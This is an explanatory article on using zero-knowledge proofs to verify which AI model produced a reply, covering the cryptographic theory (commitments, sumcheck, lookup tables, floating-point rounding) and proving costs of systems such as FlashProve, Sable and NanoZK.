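# Zero-knowledge proofs for AI claims, and whether verifiability can replace transparency in governance

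## What a zero-knowledge proof is, and how verifying a claim differs from disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised it in the 1980s as theory. Its first large practical use was in cryptocurrencies, where it lets people show that a payment is valid while hiding its details. Researchers now apply it to AI models because the companies that run the most capable models make claims about them that outsiders mostly have to take on trust.

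When someone uses a commercial model over the internet, the company states which model wrote the reply, but the user cannot confirm this. A regulator also cannot confirm what data the model learned from, or whether the model now answering the public is the one that evaluators tested. If the company published the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), outsiders could at least inspect them. But weights are valuable property and very expensive to produce, as Wang (2025) points out in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs secret.

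Users have reason to doubt which model replied, because substituting a cheaper one saves the provider money. A service that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, could answer with the 70-billion version or with a quantized copy of the large one, whose numbers take up fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this saving as the basic incentive for providers to substitute models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two other possible sources of a mismatch: a routing service between user and developer, and an attacker who tampers with the text in transit. Some mismatches are innocent, or at least disclosed. According to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies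 the user. The same report mentions providers that change a model's weights but keep its name.

Reading the replies closely doesn't settle the matter. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the writing of four models from that of their quantized copies, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy was about 50 percent, or chance level, although the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart about 98 percent of the time. Asking the model what it is works little better. The models usually gave their family name and developer, but direct questions about details such as parameter count succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

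### The two balls

Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* gives a version of the standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof. Peggy has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Victor, who is colour-blind, that she can tell them apart, without revealing which is red.

Victor takes one ball in each hand, shows them to Peggy, then puts his hands behind his back and randomly either swaps the balls or leaves them where they are. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If Peggy can see the colours, she answers correctly every time. If she is bluffing, she has to guess, and she survives one round with probability 1/2, two rounds with probability 1/4, and k rounds with probability 1/2^k. Victor can never be certain, but he can make the chance of being fooled as small as he likes by playing more rounds. After twenty rounds,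 a cheat has about one chance in a million (1 in 1,048,576) of surviving. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?*, which describes a variant of the game, puts the odds after thirty rounds below one in a billion.

He has learned nothing about what the colours are. Peggy's correct answers only told him whether he had swapped the balls, which he already knew, so he could have written out the whole conversation without her.

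That last observation is the core of the formal definition, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the paper that founded the field, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They illustrate it with a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could produce equally plausible conversations at the typewriter without calling, the officer gives away essentially zero knowledge, so the call is a waste of time.

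A zero-knowledge proof has to satisfy three conditions. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues defined "negligible" precisely: for a statement n bits long and every k, the chance of error must fall below 1/n^k once n is large enough. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier could have generated everything it sees without the prover's help. Soundness matters most to a suspicious regulator because it doesn't depend on trusting the prover. In Goldwasser and colleagues' 1985 setting, the verifier has to trust only that its own coin tosses are random.

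Victor could have faked the conversation, so a recording of it convinces nobody else. That would be a nuisance in governance, because a developer with millions of users can't play twenty rounds of the game with each of them. The Fiat–Shamir method solves this for many proof systems by replacing the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string nobody can predict without running it. The prover runs the function on what she has already written, answers the resulting questions, and sends everything as a single message that anyone can check.

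The ball example doesn't qualify, because Victor's coin tosses have to stay secret from Peggy, and she could compute a public hash herself. A cheat facing Victor got one attempt at twenty rounds, but a cheat who prepares a message alone can discard failures and try again as often as computing power allows. Odds of one in a million are then useless, so designers aim for something closer to one in 2^100.

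### Statement, witness and commitment

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption is possible, zero-knowledge proofs exist for every claim in NP, the class of claims for which some piece of evidence exists that a computer can check quickly. The claim that a model produced a particular reply is in this class, because anyone with the weights and a record of any random choices could check it by running the model again.

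The exact claim that a proof establishes is its *statement*. For a reply from an AI model, the statement could be this:

> The prover knows weights W such that the fingerprint of W is c, and the model with weights W turns the input x into the output y.

Everyone sees c, x and y. The weights W and all the intermediate results of the calculation stay hidden, and these private values form the *witness*. Proving such a statement first requires converting the model's arithmetic into a system of equations.

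The fingerprint c is a *commitment*, which works roughly like a sealed envelope left with a notary. The developer computes it from the weights, usually with a hash function, and publishes it. A commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it, and hiding, so that nobody can recover the weights from it.

The statement would be nearly worthless without the word "knows". A hash reduces hundreds of gigabytes of weights to perhaps 32 bytes, so countless other sets of weights share any given fingerprint, and at least one of them almost surely turns x into y. The claim that suitable weights *exist* is therefore true of practically any reply. The proof has to meet a stronger condition, which *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists as knowledge soundness. Under this condition, a prover who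 convinces the verifier must actually have a witness, which here is a set of suitable weights. Nobody can feasibly find a second set with the same fingerprint, so the prover's weights have to be the ones the developer committed to.

Developers often need to commit to many items at once, such as the documents in a training set. The usual tool is a *Merkle tree*. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, serves as the commitment to the whole collection, as Computer Architecture Today's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* explains. Changing any item changes the root. The developer can also reveal one item without revealing the rest. To show that a particular document belongs to a set of 1,048,576, the developer provides the document and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root from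 them.

The kind of proof that AI researchers mention most is the *zkSNARK*, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and takes much less computation to check than the computation it covers; the smallest take up 192 bytes, according to Computer Architecture Today. Succinctness makes the method interesting for large models because users cannot rerun them on their own computers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with realistic computing power, under assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but would fail against a prover with unlimited power. Some zkSNARKs also rely on public parameters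 generated from secret random numbers, and depending on the scheme, anyone who kept those numbers might be able to forge proofs.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, applies a zkSNARK to a statement much like the one above. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports one use that is directly relevant to the regulator's worry. Independent evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model the public gets. They would collect proofs with the answers to their test questions, and users would collect proofs with their own replies. If both sets of proofs check out against the same fingerprint, the same weights produced both sets of answers. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently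 plans to deploy the system, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

### Transparency and verifiability

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as code, weights, data, documents or test results, to the public or an overseer. A claim is verifiable if someone who does not trust the claimant can check it. Disclosed information may not be enough to check a claim, and some claims can be checked without disclosing the evidence for them. People tend to confuse transparency with verifiability because showing the evidence is the most familiar way to let others check a claim.

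A system can be transparent while an important claim about it remains unverifiable. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-70B and study its published weights, but a customer who buys access to it from a hosting company can't tell whether the company's servers are running that file. An auditor can compare the service's outputs with those of the published copy, and Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test of whether the two sets come from the same distribution. When the service ran a quantized copy of one of the smaller models, the test usually detected it about 5 percent of the time, which is also the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

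Providers can make the auditor's job even harder by substituting the cheap model on only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on a newer test, treats as the hard and economically relevant case. They can also recognise audit questions and send those to the genuine model, an evasion that the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed to guard against. Meanwhile, honest providers run the same weights with different settings, so their outputs differ from those of the auditor's copy. The API-TAIL test is meant to stay valid despite these differences, where valid means a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent for any honest service. Such a test can justify suspicion or a closer look, but it gives much less certainty than Victor's one in a million. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders don't even have a reference copy to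 compare it with.

Conversely, a company can prove a claim about a model it keeps secret. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has published, but the proof reveals nothing about the weights, so the same method could also work for a private model. Users could then verify that a reply came from the model the company had committed to, but they would not learn from the proof what the model contains, what data it was trained on, or whether it is good.

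Other fields also separate verifying a claim from disclosing the information behind it. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022), which argues that law should make more use of such proofs, gives the example of a person who proves that they are an adult without revealing their name or birthday. Scientific American describes a proposal for nuclear disarmament in which inspectors confirm that a warhead is authentic without learning anything secret about its design. Even these schemes require some disclosure. For an AI claim, somebody has to publish the commitment, the exact wording of the statement and the checking software, because a verifier needs all three.

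### Three families of claim

Bamberger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of verification for algorithms that governments oversee, which are verifying an algorithm's identity, verifying its characteristics, and verifying data. Claims about AI models can be divided in much the same way.

A *proof of inference* establishes a claim about an output, namely that a model with specific committed weights produced a given text from a given input. A customer who suspects that the provider has swapped models would want this proof.

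Claims about training and data concern how a model's weights were produced. A developer might want to show that the weights resulted from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, or that the dataset had first passed through a particular filter. This is called *proof of training*, and it may have to cover an entire training run, which takes far more computation than producing a single reply.

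The remaining family covers properties of the model itself, such as its score on a safety test or its error rates for two groups of loan applicants. Suppose a developer reports 870 correct answers out of 1,000. The statement to be proved would be that the committed weights answered 870 of the 1,000 questions on a committed test correctly. This is in effect 1,000 proofs of inference and a count. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model on the market would probably care more about the count than about where any one reply came from.

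## Theory: how a neural network's computation is turned into a proof

Proofs about test scores and training runs build on the proof of inference, so its statement has to be exact.

An architecture is the list of operations a model performs, such as which matrices it multiplies and in what order, without the weights that fill those matrices. It defines a function F that takes weights and an input and returns an output. For a public input x, output y and commitment c, the statement of a proof of inference is then:

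> The prover knows weights W such that Com(W) = c and F(W, x) = y.

Com is the fingerprinting procedure. If it has to hide W completely, it also takes a secret random number as input, which the prover must know too. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) defines soundness for this statement to mean that a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of passing off another output as F(W, x).

A commercial service needs to prove a longer statement. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving whole replies from language models. Its statement also specifies how the model picks each token (a word fragment) and when it must stop. Without the stopping rule, a valid reply cut off at any point would still count as valid, so a provider could shorten answers to save money. *Sable* adds that the verifier must never take the constants inside F from the server, because a server that supplies them has in effect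 chosen its own F.

### Equations over a finite field

A computation has to be rewritten as equations before it can be proved. The equations use numbers from a *finite field*, which in the simplest case is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Addition and multiplication work as usual, but each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. This arithmetic is exact. Most of the soundness arguments below also rely on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field equals zero at no more than d points. In a field with billions of elements, a random point will almost never be one of them.

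DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, give a small example, here with simpler names. To prove that y = (a² − 4)(b + 3c) − 2, the prover introduces one intermediate value w and splits the formula into two equations with one multiplication each:

> a · a = w + 4
>
> w · (b + 3c) = y + 2

For a = 3, b = 2 and c = −1, the solution is w = 5 and y = −7, where −7 is shorthand for p − 7. No other value of y satisfies both equations for these values of a, b and c. The verifier sees a, b, c and y, while w is part of the witness. A language model requires billions of equations of the same kind.

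Comparisons are harder to express in this format than sums and products. Elements of a finite field are neither positive nor negative, because −1 and p − 1 are the same element. To prove that one number is at least as large as another, the prover writes their difference in binary and shows that every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, so it is 0 or 1, and that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the difference. For k-bit numbers, each comparison adds k variables and k + 1 equations. Division also needs comparisons, because the remainder has to be smaller than the divisor.

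The remainders could also let a prover cheat. If p were 7, a prover could claim that 3 × 4 = 5, because 12 leaves the remainder 5. Some systems prevent this by using numbers about 256 bits wide, so that no value in a neural network comes near p, but arithmetic on such numbers is slow. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which fits in one machine word. A single entry of a matrix product can be the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and reach a quarter of that prime, so Solberg had to prove for every equation that neither side can grow large enough to wrap around.

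The prover then runs the model and records every intermediate value. Solberg counts roughly 600 billion values to commit to when 16,384 tokens pass through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. The prover packs these values into polynomials and commits to the polynomials. The prover can later reveal a committed polynomial's value at one point, with a short proof that the value is right.

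The prover must commit to all the values before it learns the random numbers used to test them. In a non-interactive proof, the Fiat–Shamir hash enforces this order because it takes the commitments as input.

### Checking a matrix product

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices. Fortunately, checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the basic method in the 1970s. Take these matrices, written row by row:

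> A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The prover claims that AB = C. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. First, Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23). Then A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). On the other side, Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), so the verifier accepts the claim. If the prover had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

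Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D contains a nonzero entry, and the check passes only if that row multiplied by r gives zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the entry that multiplies the nonzero one makes the sum zero, so with a random r, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. The verifier must not reveal r until the prover has committed to C. A prover who knows that r will be (1, 2) can replace the bottom row of C with (45, 49), which also gives 45 + 98 = 143. With r = (1, 3), the same forgery gives 192 instead of the correct 193.

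Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The check takes 3n², because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For the 2-by-2 example, the check takes more work, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. At n = 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, it takes about 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion, or roughly 1,700 times fewer.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have both matrices, but one of them holds the secret weights, so proof systems have the prover do the check and prove that it passed. A 2025 paper by Wang, unrelated to NanoZK, uses a variant that reduces each side of the equation AB = C to a single number. The prover multiplies the entries of C by successive powers of a random number z and adds the results. With z = 2, this gives 19 + 2·22 + 4·43 + 8·50 = 635. Applying matching powers of z to the columns of A and the rows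 of B gives (1 + 4·3)(5 + 2·6) + (2 + 4·4)(7 + 2·8) = 13·17 + 18·23, which is also 635. For an a-by-n matrix times an n-by-b matrix, this reduces the number of equations from about anb to about an + nb. Wang used it to build ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.

### The sumcheck protocol

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) finds that most provers for large models rely on a different tool, the *sumcheck protocol*. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum without the verifier adding up the terms.

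Suppose the prover claims that the polynomial g(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2y + 4xy adds up to 18 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 1, 4, 3 and 10.)

In the first round, the prover sums g over y only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4 + 10x. The verifier substitutes x = 0 and x = 1, checks that the two values add up to the claimed total, 4 + 14 = 18, and picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 4 + 10·5 = 54, a sum of two terms instead of four.

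In the second round, the prover sends g(5, y) = 16 + 22y. The verifier checks that 16 + 38 = 54 and picks a random value for y, say 3. This gives 16 + 66 = 82. No sum is left, so the verifier computes g(5, 3) once, gets 82, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover lies and claims 19. The first message has to add up to 19, so the prover cannot send the true polynomial and sends, for example, 4 + 11x. At x = 5 this gives 59 instead of 54, so the prover has to defend another false claim. In the second round the prover might send 16 + 27y, since 16 + 43 = 59. At y = 3 this gives 97, but g(5, 3) is 82, so the verifier rejects. The prover could have gotten away with the lie in the first round only if the true and false polynomials had been equal at the verifier's random point. Here they are equal only at x = 0, because two different straight lines cross at most once.

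If each of n variables appears to at most the power d, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nd divided by the size of the field. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so about a million terms take 20. The prover still has to work through all the terms, but the number left halves every round. A cheating prover can retry a non-interactive proof in private, so a field of two billion elements would be too small for the random challenges. Solberg draws them from a larger field of about 2^124 elements that contains the smaller one.

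To use sumcheck on matrices, the prover needs to express them as polynomials. If the rows and columns of the matrices above are numbered from 0, the entry of A in row i and column k is 1 + 2i + k, the entry of B in row k and column j is 5 + 2k + j, and the entry of C in row i and column j is 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij. These formulas also have values outside the matrices, so the verifier can pick a random point, say i = 2 and j = 3, where the formula for C gives 100. If C = AB, this must equal the sum of A(2, k) · B(k, 3) over k = 0 and k = 1, which is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100.

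That is a sum, so the prover and verifier can run sumcheck on it. The prover sends the polynomial (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier checks that its values at k = 0 and k = 1 add up correctly, 40 + 60 = 100, and then picks k = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. This reduces the claim about all of C to a claim about one value of A and one value of B. The verifier still has to check that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

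### Joining the layers

If B is a weight matrix, the prover proves the claim B(4, 3) = 16 by opening the commitment to the weights at that point. A holds the previous layer's output, so another sumcheck can reduce the claim A(2, 4) = 9 to claims about that layer's weights and input.

Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, developed this layer-by-layer construction with Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It is called GKR, after their initials. The chain runs backwards through the network, from the output y to the input x, both of which the verifier has. In Solberg's version, the prover makes two passes over the model and never needs to hold more than one layer's intermediate values in memory.

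Real networks branch and rejoin, so the chain becomes a graph. In *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), each sumcheck in this graph passes claims to later ones. The prover can batch sumchecks unless one depends on another's result.

Other systems, such as NanoZK, prove each layer separately. Each proof includes a commitment to the layer's input and one to its output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Many machines can then work on different layers at once. The chances of error add up across the layers, but each is tiny, and Wang's NanoZK paper bounds the total for a 32-layer model at about 3 × 10^−37. ZK-DeepSeek also merges its partial proofs in pairs, with each new proof certifying that the two it replaces were valid, until one short proof remains.

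These steps alone don't hide the weights, because the messages in an ordinary sumcheck are sums over the witness and leak information about it. To fix this, Benno and colleagues have the prover send commitments to the messages instead of the messages themselves. The prover then mixes the real witness with a random one and proves that the verifier's checks would have succeeded.

Solberg left such protection out of Sable, so each proof reveals 153 small random pieces of an encoded copy of every column of weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client would hold about half of each encoded column, which is enough to calculate all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for open models. FlashProve avoids the leak, but each of its commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

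### Non-linear functions and lookup tables

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that can't be computed with addition and multiplication alone. Softmax uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, normalization divides by a square root, and an activation function such as GELU maps each value to a point on a smooth curve. Writing these functions out as field equations would take a great deal of computation.

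Sometimes the prover can supply the answer and prove only that it is right. For the square root in normalization, ZK-DeepSeek's prover provides a whole number R and shows that R² ≤ N < (R + 1)², where N is the number under the root. If N is 30, R must be 5. The proof requires two comparisons but no procedure for computing square roots.

More often, the prover uses a *lookup table*. Everyone agrees in advance on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair used in the computation appears in it. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 rows, one for each possible 16-bit input. Rounding inputs to fit the table caused an average error of 0.026 percent for GELU. Errors built up slowly across layers. In a small 12-layer network, using tables in all 12 layers caused less than three times the error of using them in one.

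The prover cannot point to the rows it used, because that would reveal the intermediate values. LogUp, a method Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, avoids this. Take a table of squares with the rows (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A random number, say 10, combines each pair into one number, input + 10 · output, so that the rows become 0, 11, 42 and 93. Suppose the computation used (2, 4) twice and (3, 9) once. The prover commits to how often each row occurred and shows that the following equation holds at a random value of Z:

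> 1/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93) = 2/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93)

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one term for each row in use, multiplied by its count. If the prover had used the false pair (2, 5), the left side would contain 1/(Z − 52). No choice of counts on the right could produce that term, because 52 isn't in the table.

A cheat could still use the same false pair p times without changing the sum, where p is the number of elements in the field. The p copies of the false term add up to p/(Z − 52), which is zero because p equals zero in that field. This would be unlikely to matter in a large field, but Solberg's 16,384-token example needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. To prevent such cheating, Sable divides the lookups into batches of about a billion, each with its own counts.

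Lookup tables work only if the numbers have few bits, because a table for every 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion rows. DeStefano and colleagues consider tables worthwhile only when they are small, with 256 rows for example, or have a regular algebraic structure. Solberg uses one shared table of about 67 million rows, and Benno and colleagues split large regular tables into smaller parts. Each approach requires first converting the model's numbers into integers that fit the tables.

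### The floating-point problem

This conversion is the main difficulty in the construction, because AI models normally run on *floating-point* numbers rather than integers. A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After every operation, the chip rounds the result to the digits available.

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers for each entry of a matrix product, and the order can change with the software and with the number of requests it handles together. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can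 change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

The statement "F(W, x) = y" therefore has no definite meaning for floating-point inference until someone specifies the order of operations and the rounding, which is possible in principle. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can reproduce by simulating the processor. This helps an inspector who reruns the computation, but a prover would still have to express each rounding step as field equations, usually several for every bit, for trillions of operations.

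Most systems avoid the problem by proving the computation of a quantized model. In Sable, the weights are integers from −127 to 127, and each column or matrix has a scale factor that converts them back to their original scale. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions does not matter. The system applies the scale factor once, after the sum, and rounds the result by a rule specified in the statement being proved.

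The quantized model's outputs differ somewhat from the original's. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual 16-bit floating-point version on Wikipedia text. Both versions ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3 percent of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. The difference was smaller on whole tasks: integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another.

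A provider who wants to prove its replies therefore has to serve the integer model. If it serves the floating-point model and tries to prove the integer one, their outputs will soon differ, and even an honest provider will be unable to produce a valid proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these failures would also leak information, because they depend on hidden intermediate values. An attacker who sends enough requests could learn about those values by seeing which replies lack proofs.

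### Proving approximate arithmetic

Two recent systems are designed to prove the rounded computation itself. Spain, by DeStefano and colleagues, replaces exact equations with approximate ones. For example, single-precision arithmetic gives z = 2 ÷ 5 as about 0.400000006, which does not satisfy the exact equation 5z = 2. Spain requires only that 5z and 2 differ by no more than a small tolerance, and here they differ by about 0.00000003. Division then takes one constraint, while the usual encoding needs at least one per bit.

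Spain's prover commits to its values as ordinary fractions. The verifier then picks a random prime that determines the finite field, so the prover cannot choose false values that happen to work in that field. DeStefano and colleagues tested Spain on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on fluid simulations and other numerical programs. Users have to work out what tolerance in the equations corresponds to an acceptable error in each operation. The resulting statement is weaker, because it establishes only that the model *could* have produced the output, given the rounding in the arithmetic. Spain also does not try to hide the witness.

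Song wants to leave the provider's serving software unchanged. While the model runs in its native 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point format, FlashProve-Next records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. The prover commits to this record, and a hash then picks random blocks to check. The proof recomputes each chosen block from its recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output, allowing for the rounding error the hardware can cause in one step. Because every check starts from the recorded input, errors do not accumulate from block to block. In tests with five models, the tolerances rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix products.

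The guarantee covers only large-scale cheating. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every reply and never fail a check. If at least half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability at most 1/2^105. A provider who tries 2^64 times has about a 1 in 2^41 chance of success. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song argues that the default is strict enough for realistic fraud, since a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. The default would be much less suitable for a regulator worried about a few altered words.

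The tolerance for rounding error also lets a provider skip some work. When a language model reads a long text, most earlier tokens have almost no influence on the next one, so leaving out the least important ones can keep the result within the tolerance. Song measured how much work an ideal cheat could avoid this way with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the proof covered only the outputs of each attention step, the cheat could avoid 12 to 15 percent of the work at about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55 percent at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more quantity from each attention step cut these figures to 6 to 8 percent and 19 to 37 percent. Any system that accepts honest rounding will have some version of this problem, because the omitted work changes the result no more than rounding does.

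### Random choice of tokens

Language models usually draw each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A dishonest provider can therefore also cheat by choosing any token with a nonzero probability and claiming that it was drawn at random.

To prevent this, the statement has to fix the randomness. In Sable, the client sends a random number along with the prompt. A hash of that number, the prompt, the weight commitment and the settings produces a seed r, and the function to be proved becomes F(W, x, r). For the tenth token, the system hashes r with the token's position. Suppose three tokens have sampling weights 5, 3 and 2, and the hash corresponds to the fraction 0.62. Multiplying 0.62 by the total weight of 10 and rounding down gives 6. The first token covers the numbers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 to 9, so the model must output the second token.

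Since the seed determines every draw, the prover can pass the prompt and the finished reply through the model together instead of generating the reply again one token at a time. It then proves, at each position in the reply, that the rule selects the token that comes next. The provider can no longer choose the outcome, but it could refuse requests until a client's random number leads to a reply it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt.

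Song's design uses random numbers from the client and the server, along with a secret sampling key that the provider commits to in advance. The provider could still try many server numbers and keep the one that gives the result it prefers. Song explicitly excludes this from the guarantee.

According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random draws. By default, each proof covers a single token and confirms that it was the integer model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

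## Measurements: what it costs to prove which model gave an answer

Making a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Researchers measure this as the *proving overhead*, the computing time to make the proof divided by the time to run the computation. With an overhead of 50, a reply that took one second to compute takes 50 seconds to prove on the same hardware. The best provers for large language models at the end of 2026 have overheads of roughly 40 to 95.

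### From image classifiers to language models

The first practical proofs of neural networks, in 2021 and 2022, covered image classifiers. One of these systems, zkCNN, introduced a sumcheck-based method for convolutional networks, according to Solberg. Researchers then turned to GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving one pass of that model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. A one-time commitment to the weights took another 986 seconds.

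*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented more efficient ways to prove both the matrix products and the non-linear functions of a language model. Its prover took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on a 16-core server without a GPU. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues later ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine for *zkComposer* (2026). For 64 tokens, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to run and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

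Although 192 cores were available, proving stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because additional threads only waited for data from memory. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore split the proof into parts for separate cores, as NanoZK does, but divided up the input tokens as well as the layers. This made proving up to 6.84 times faster. A small machine can instead prove the parts one after another, which takes up to 8.1 times less memory. Even if the largest speedup applied to the 64-token example, the overhead would still be a factor of over 200.

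A prover that handles each token of a reply separately has to prove the same context repeatedly. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, avoid this by proving the whole reply at once. On servers without GPUs, their system handled up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters.

Xia and colleagues also list a much higher proving speed, 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, which the company Attestable reported on its blog. That model is more than a hundred times larger than the one in the DeepProve test. Attestable used a single H100, the successor to the A100, and its proofs took up 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Xia and colleagues measured six provers themselves, but Attestable's was not one of them.

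### FlashProve

The most detailed public test on a model of commercial size used FlashProve, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts*. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component, the router, sends each token to only a few of them. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

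The provider first commits to the weights offline, which takes about 39 minutes per model, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each client downloads the resulting 6.5 MB commitment once, and it lasts for about 16 million requests.

The prover generates the proofs after the model has answered, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. The weights are too big for a single 80 GB GPU, so they stay in main memory and pass through the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. The prover needs about 290 GB of main memory.

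Proving many requests together is faster because they share the time spent loading and handling the weights. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) gives speeds for different batch sizes on one H100 with 24 processor cores. A single request ran at 17.41 tokens a second, and a batch of 24 ran at 111.23. A batch of 64 reached 123.31, but the developers consider that size unreliable on an 80 GB card. At these speeds, a 1,024-token request would take about 59 seconds to prove alone. In a batch of 24 such requests, each would use about 9 seconds of GPU time, but every user would wait nearly four minutes.

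The prover also saves work by handling only the experts that the tokens used. This could easily leak information about the model, because the router's weights determine which experts each token goes to. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights has to hide those choices too.

The verifier needs no GPU. For a request of 1,024 tokens, it receives 18.78 MB of data, several thousand times the size of the text. Checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 threads and about 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop could do it, but this is too slow to repeat after every message in a conversation.

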